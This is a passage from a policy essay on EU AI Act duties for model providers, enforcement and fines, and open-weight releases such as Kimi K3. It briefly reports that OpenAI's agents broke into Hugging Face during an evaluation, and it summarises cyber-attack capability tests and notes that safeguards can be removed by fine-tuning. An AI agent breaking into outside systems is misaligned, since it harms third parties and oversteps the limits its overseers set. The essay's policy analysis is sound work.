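TrainCo and SalesCo, the hypothetical companies that could split their duties under the state laws, would find it harder to do so in the EU. If SalesCo commissioned the model and sells it under its own name, SalesCo is the provider. If TrainCo built the model for itself and licensed it to SalesCo, TrainCo is probably the provider. The companies could dispute which description fits, but the Commission could decide from their contract without asking who owns either company.

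The consortium rule is the vaguest because the Commission decides case by case whether the coordinator or the consortium is the provider. A consortium may have no money or staff of its own. A university that agrees to coordinate a research project could owe the safety duties for a model that other members trained and control.

#### Modified models

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than 1 × 10^25 operations. That would take 2,000 H100s almost five months at 40% of peak speed and cost about $14 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. Few companies modify models on this scale, and the Commission admits that the rule is mostly for the future.

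If the company doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that adds 5 × 10^24 operations to this model would therefore become a provider only if it didn't know the original compute. For other models, the fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10^22.

The new provider of a modified model has to document only the modification. But a modified version of a systemic-risk model also counts as a systemic-risk model, so its new provider has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties.

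Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission doesn't say whether successive modifications count together toward the compute limit. Three rounds of 4 × 10^24 operations each would exceed the limit together, though no single round would. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total, but one company's total would miss a case in which three companies each did one round and passed the model on.

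The European Commission does consider effective control in one case, when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and it may be unclear which of them has modified it. In a footnote to its guidelines, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor. A customer that never receives the weights would then have a good argument that the developer is still the provider.

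The one-third test applies only to a company that isn't acting on the original provider's behalf. So if a subsidiary modifies its parent's model on the parent's instructions, the result is still the parent's model, however much compute the subsidiary used.

#### Models whose makers exclude the EU

A developer outside the EU can keep its model off the EU market by excluding distribution and use there "in a clear and unequivocal way". If a German company then builds the model into an app and sells the app in the EU, that company becomes the provider of the model.

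This leaves regulators someone they can hold responsible, but the German company would have to document training it didn't carry out and summarise data it may never have seen. If training the model had taken more than 10^25 operations, the company would also have to assess the systemic risks. In practice, a company that took the rule seriously would choose another model.

### When the maker ignores the Act

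A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market there. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the appointment requires a written mandate, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, can ask for a copy. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) explains that authorities must be able to deal with the representative as well as, or instead of, the provider. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from appointing a representative.

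A representative gives the Commission an address in the EU and someone accountable for the documents. Article 101 imposes its fines on providers, so the Commission can't collect them from the representative. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, which would alert the Commission to the problem but leave it without its contact.

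A developer that sells a chatbot to Europeans online is still the provider even if it has no office or representative in the EU and ignores regulators. Failing to appoint a representative is a further breach. Almost none of the developer's duties pass to anyone else. The Act sets duties for importers of AI systems, mainly high-risk ones, but has none for importers of models. A European company that builds a product on the model is responsible for its own product, and users have duties such as labelling deepfakes, but neither has to assess the model's systemic risks.

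It is slightly perverse that a European company using a foreign developer's model becomes the model's provider if the developer carefully excluded the EU, but not if the developer simply ignored EU law. In the second case, the company has a right to complain to the AI Office about the developer, but it may not want to draw attention to a model that its own product depends on.

#### Keeping a model off the market

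The Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

A recall is a serious threat to a company that wants European customers. But a developer that ignores the Commission's letters can also ignore a recall, because the Commission can only request measures from the provider itself. The Commission would need another law, or voluntary help, to get app stores, payment companies or internet providers to cut the developer off. The big American cloud companies would be the easiest to persuade, since they have large European businesses to protect.

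Regulators can also act against products that use the model. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that national authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office supervises a system instead when the same company made both the system and its model. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists exceptions in areas such as policing, border control and the courts. A national authority could take a German company's app off the market if the app itself broke the rules, and the model's foreign developer would lose that customer.

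#### Collecting a fine

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can fine a provider if it finds that the provider intentionally or negligently withheld or falsified information, ignored a requested measure, refused access to a model that the Commission wanted to evaluate, or broke the Act's other rules.

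The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company that had a turnover of $10 billion every quarter, as OpenAI did in the third quarter of 2026, could be fined up to $1.2 billion, far above New York's penalties.

A Commission fine is enforceable in every EU country, much like a court judgment. Authorities could seize a provider's European bank accounts or perhaps money that European customers owed it. This works for a company like Google. The Commission fined Google €890 million in July 2026 under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

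The Act is hard to enforce against a provider with nothing in Europe, because courts in the United States and elsewhere generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments. Data-protection regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million or more. Clearview has no European office and disputes that EU law applies to it. A model maker in the same position could also refuse to pay, as long as it never wanted to open a European office, sell shares in Europe or sign large European customers.

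### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, probably on the 24th. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday.

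Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler describes additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, which may be Mondaq's first set.

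The requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. Ignoring a request is riskier for a model provider, because Article 101 also lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a request about its model.

On 11 October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and had not named them. Arab48 said the answers were about safety and security, whereas Mondaq links the figure of 30 to copyright and training data. A request can lead to formal proceedings, but it doesn't mean the Commission has found a breach.

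According to etailment, the Commission is also building secure environments where it can test models itself, and says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI. Running its own tests would make the Commission less dependent on what providers report. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before their release.

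No known dispute has concerned who counts as the provider. This is only weak evidence that the definition works, because the best-known developers sell models under their own names, and several, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. A less prominent company could have replied in September that it wasn't the provider without outsiders knowing.

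The more immediate problem is when a company becomes a provider. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. If the agents were using an unreleased model, OpenAI could argue that it had not yet placed that model on the market and so wasn't its provider.

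Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the Commission had promised to clarify which duties apply before release, but that the guidelines contain no significant explanation. The Commission could still argue that a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run and that the provider must manage its risks from then on. But if a developer caused serious harm with a model it never sold in Europe, the Commission might first have to establish that the Act applied.

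A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### Whether the Commission can ignore ownership

The best argument for duties based on roles is that a developer can hide its shareholders behind several holding companies but has to identify itself to sell anything. The AI Office could therefore write to more than 30 companies 22 days after its powers began, whereas Commerce needed about two years to investigate and restrict Megaspeed. The comparison somewhat overstates the Commission's advantage, because sending a letter is much easier than imposing a sanction and the providers had already had a year to prepare.

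Megaspeed has no duties under the Act's rules for models, because it rents out chips. But if one of its customers trained a model and released it in Europe under the customer's own name, that customer would be the provider. The Commission could then demand documents from the customer without working out whether Alice Huang or anyone else controlled it.

The main counterargument is that the provider may not be the one making the decisions. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the industry into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. Parent companies, investors and cloud suppliers are not on that list unless they also fill one of those roles. For example, Google's funding terms could push Anthropic to release a model early, but Anthropic would still owe all the safety duties.

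In the hypothetical case with five kinds of control, the developer needs its cloud company's consent to move a training run to other machines. If the Commission asked the developer to withdraw the model from Europe, the developer could comply alone. But if the Commission asked it to retrain the model under stricter security that only another data centre could provide, the cloud company could block the move without breaching any duty of its own.

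Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models could raise a similar problem. OpenAI would probably be the provider, so the Commission might need another legal basis to make Microsoft stop serving a recalled model.

Ownership matters most when the provider has little money. Suppose a rich company creates a subsidiary to train and release a model, and the subsidiary has no revenue. If the Commission can count only the subsidiary's turnover, the maximum fine is €15 million, much less than the $86 million the ninety-day training run would cost. In competition cases, the Commission can hold a parent company liable if it had decisive influence over the subsidiary, and it presumes this influence when the parent owns all of the subsidiary. Article 101 refers to the provider's own turnover, so it is unclear whether the courts would let the Commission hold the parent liable here. To try, the Commission would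 have to identify the parent and establish how much control it had.

Membership in a corporate group already affects which regulator supervises an AI system. Mondaq reports that the AI Office oversees a system if its maker belongs to the same group as the provider of the underlying model. The 2025 guidelines mentioned only systems and models with the same provider, so the extension to corporate groups probably came with the amendments. A national authority now has to know whether two companies belong to the same group before it can tell whether it is responsible for a chatbot.

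The argument for assigning duties by role is stronger for duties that a provider can carry out itself, such as documenting a model, testing it or withdrawing its own service. It is weaker where the provider can't pay a fine or needs someone else's consent to comply. The Commission could partly address this without a new law, because it can request any information it needs to check compliance with the safety duties, and that could reasonably include who can approve or stop a release.

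## Open-weight release: rules for models that no one can recall

The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a model, but a recall achieves little once the provider has published the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running, copying and changing the model. On 27 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, probably the most capable model that anyone could download at the time. Until that day, Moonshot could have withdrawn K3 from every user by switching off its own service.

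### How control of Kimi K3 changed on 27 July

Moonshot launched K3 on its own platform on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The decision was Moonshot's, though the Chinese government could presumably have stopped it. Moonshot said it believed in open weights because they give users more control over their data, according to *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It also had a commercial reason, because within days of the launch it had run out of computing capacity and stopped taking new subscribers. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets K3 spread on other companies' machines.

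The weights are a 1.56-terabyte download on Hugging Face. Moonshot or Hugging Face could delete that page, but neither could delete the copies people have already made. People can also run downloaded weights without using the developer's service. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with another Chinese company's model for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), running the weights on its own cloud servers.

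Few people can run K3 at home. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 20 of them. Three standard eight-chip servers would hold the model with some memory left to run it, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $35,000 a month. A hospital group or a criminal gang could afford that. BIS's rule on rented chips starts at the equivalent of 758 H100s, enough to run about 30 copies, so it restricts training much more than the use of a finished model.

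Most users will therefore go through a hosting company. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, reports that seven companies were already offering K3 on release day through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts. These hosts can monitor their customers and close accounts. Ansari found that fine-tuning can remove a model's built-in safeguards, while platform controls can remain in place. A government could also order the hosts within its reach to drop K3. That would cut off most casual users, but someone planning a serious attack could rent 24 chips and run a private copy.

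Compute gives governments more influence over Moonshot's next model. The company rents much of its computing power abroad, and its next flagship, K4, could slip to about mid-2027 if it loses that access entirely, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Losing access would not affect K3. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of training K3 on banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models, though Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation. Even if the official is right, penalizing Moonshot would not stop any copy of K3 from working.

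### What the licence asks and who can enforce it

Moonshot's licence lets people use, modify and distribute K3, with conditions for larger businesses. If a company sells access to language models and, together with its affiliates, took in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display K3's branding, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*. TechInformed notes that neither condition applies to internal use.

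These conditions protect Moonshot's income and name, but they don't stop a user from attacking a computer network. Moonshot can enforce them against a well-known host because it can see the host advertising K3, but it has no way to detect a private copy. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, since a computer sets the numbers during training. Moonshot could treat the licence as a contract instead, but somebody who got the files from a friend may never have agreed to it.

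Hosts add their own terms. Databricks, an American company that offers Moonshot's models, forbids its customers from using them to build or distil competing models. Databricks can enforce this by closing a customer's account, which Moonshot cannot do to someone who downloads the weights.

The licence may also give Washington some influence that it wouldn't have over a model released without conditions. If the Treasury imposed sanctions on Moonshot, large American hosts could probably no longer sign or pay for the agreements they need. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would be less effective, because the list restricts what Americans send to a company, not what they download from it.

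### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If open models are only a few months behind closed ones, a rule that covers only closed models delays public access to a dangerous ability by about that long. Researchers measure the gap by finding the closed model that an open one matches and comparing their release dates, but the estimate depends on which tests they use.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate result for cyber abilities. CAISI uses its own set of tests, including in an evaluation that Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* summarises. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only cyber abilities in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

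| Measure | Open model tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall | Leading open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on simulated attacks |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

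CAISI and Epoch, the two organisations that measured both cyber and overall ability, disagree about where open models are further behind the frontier. CAISI found a smaller gap in cyber than overall for GLM-5.2, while Epoch's figures, which cover different models and dates, suggest the reverse. A reasonable estimate of the gap is four to eight months. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

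AISI and CAISI tested K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before the model's weights came out. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. Another test of 41 tasks measured how often models reached the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. K3 never did, while the best closed models did so in 20 tasks on average. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

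By late October, Epoch AI was reporting that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. These tests show that a model described as "several months behind" can still be dangerous, but they don't measure three months of progress because K3 took different tests.

A gap of a few months can be useful if defenders spend it fixing software. Closed developers may also be able to widen the gap by making their models harder to distill. The Business Times' sources say that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, missed its November date for GLM-5.5. Anthropic said in September that it had linked almost 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation.

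### What the law requires at the moment of release

The EU AI Act partially exempts providers of open models. If a provider publishes the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to keep technical documentation or supply information to companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

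K3 probably doesn't qualify, for two reasons. The Commission's guidelines don't accept a licence as open if some commercial users need a separate one, and K3 probably used more than 10^25 operations in training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. It would pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11)), which is roughly what Moonshot reported using for the much smaller K2.

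If so, Moonshot has the full safety duties of a provider in the EU, including testing K3 and reducing its risks. But the Commission could not enforce those duties until six days after the weights came out. It also has little power over people who modify the model, because removing K3's refusals would take a tiny fraction of the compute needed to count as the provider of a modified version.

The laws in California, New York and Illinois probably don't apply to K3. Reaching their threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 160 trillion training tokens. Reinforcement learning also counts toward the threshold, but it would have to add a great deal to make up the difference. Z.ai is also too small for the heavier duties, which start at $500 million in revenue, since CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million. A large American developer that published a frontier model would have to provide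 its usual report and risk summary by the time of release, but none of the three states requires it to get permission first.

The federal AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, but it exempted published weights. A developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a laboratory in India, but not to post them online, where the same laboratory could download them. Holland & Knight reports that the Commerce Department never enforced the weights control and formally removed it in November 2026.

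The exemption made some legal sense, because US export rules generally don't cover published information and a licence requirement for publishing would have faced a free-speech challenge. The rule also exempted closed models trained with less compute than the largest published one, since restricting a model does little good when anyone can download a stronger one. The EU's code of practice similarly lifts its security commitments for a model if a more capable one is available to download. Under both provisions, one company's decision to publish a model can loosen the rules for its competitors.

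The White House's voluntary pre-release review reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### When someone steals the weights

A thief can spread a model as permanently as a publisher can, but when a model is stolen, regulators don't know whom to hold responsible. Moonshot, by contrast, identified itself and announced its release deadline in advance. Someone who copies a closed model's weights has good reason to stay hidden and may never publish them, so the developer might not learn of the theft until the model is used in an attack.

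Trade-secret and computer-misuse laws already make theft a crime, but they only help if investigators can find the thief. In March 2023, somebody posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but copies kept circulating.

Only the security duties that California and the EU place on the original custodian can work before a theft. One practical measure is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A file the size of K3 takes about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit a second, but about two weeks at ten megabits a second, which gives security staff much more time to notice. Anthropic announced such limits in 2025.

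Reporting duties are weaker in California, where the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and that harm could occur long after anyone could have contained the copy. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice promise to report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

Both sets of duties also leave a gap when the developer isn't the only company holding the model. A thief could attack one of the clouds that serve Anthropic's models instead of Anthropic itself, but the law places the security duty on the developer, which then has to pass it on by contract.

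### Arguments about duties before publication

The case for acting before release is that a mistake is permanent. AISI points out that developers can no longer monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw a model after publishing it. If a test finds a serious danger a month before the planned release, the developer loses some time fixing the model, but a month after release it can only warn people. The joint test of K3 came out a week after the launch, and its overall cyber score relied on a single benchmark, which is too little evidence for an irreversible decision.

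Researchers have good reasons to object, because they need weights to study how models work, and AISI says some of its own safety research depends on them. A developer could give selected researchers private access, but it could then refuse access to its critics. A fairer rule would delay only the most capable models for a fixed period and leave the great majority of releases alone.

Competition is another reason to be careful. Open models are often much cheaper, for attackers as well as other users. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. As of July, about 50 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had reportedly signed a letter against sweeping restrictions on open weights, while Amazon and Anthropic had not. Views differ within OpenAI. Krywko quotes Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures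 and a co-author of the proposal for entity-based regulation, as saying that a world dominated by open models could be "a dystopian hellscape".

Defenders use open-weight models too. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences. His point is convincing for hospitals but less so for large technology companies, which can update their systems quickly.

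The argument about concentration of power is harder to answer. Users of Fable 5 lost access in June because of a letter from the Commerce Department. A hospital in Lyon that ran K3 on its own machines would not have lost the model that way. But the hospital would have this independence because nobody can switch the model off, which also makes the model dangerous, so no rule can preserve the independence and remove the danger. A government can only decide which models are safe enough to publish, and that gives it another kind of power over information.

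The best objection to a duty before release is that it might bind the wrong companies. An American law would apply at once to Meta or OpenAI, but the leading open models come from China. BIS could in principle respond by requiring Chinese customers, as a condition of licences for overseas data centres, to submit their models for testing before publishing them. That might work on Moonshot, which relies heavily on foreign data centres. It would work less well on Z.ai and DeepSeek, which have been developing systems with Huawei's chips, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). It could also push Moonshot towards Huawei's chips.

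### Duties that only work in advance

Some duties can still bind somebody after publication, while others apply to nobody unless the developer has already carried them out.

| Duty | Who can carry it out | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | The developer | Too late for copies already made |
| Test the model and delay or cancel the release | The developer | Others can test it, but no one can cancel the release |
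| Protect the weights from theft | The developer and any cloud company that holds a copy | Pointless |
| Monitor users and close accounts | Each hosting company | Still possible, except for private copies |
| Refuse chips or computing time | Chip suppliers and cloud companies | Still possible for large users |

The first two duties require a regulator to know who the developer is before the release. If the regulator finds out later, it can punish the developer and perhaps discourage the next one, but the model stays available. The regulator doesn't need to know who owns the developer, as long as it can take action against the company itself and the company has something to lose.

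British and American officials knew the name and deadline of the company behind K3, and had tested the model before the weights came out. Identification was therefore not the problem, but neither government had an obvious legal power to make a company in Beijing wait.
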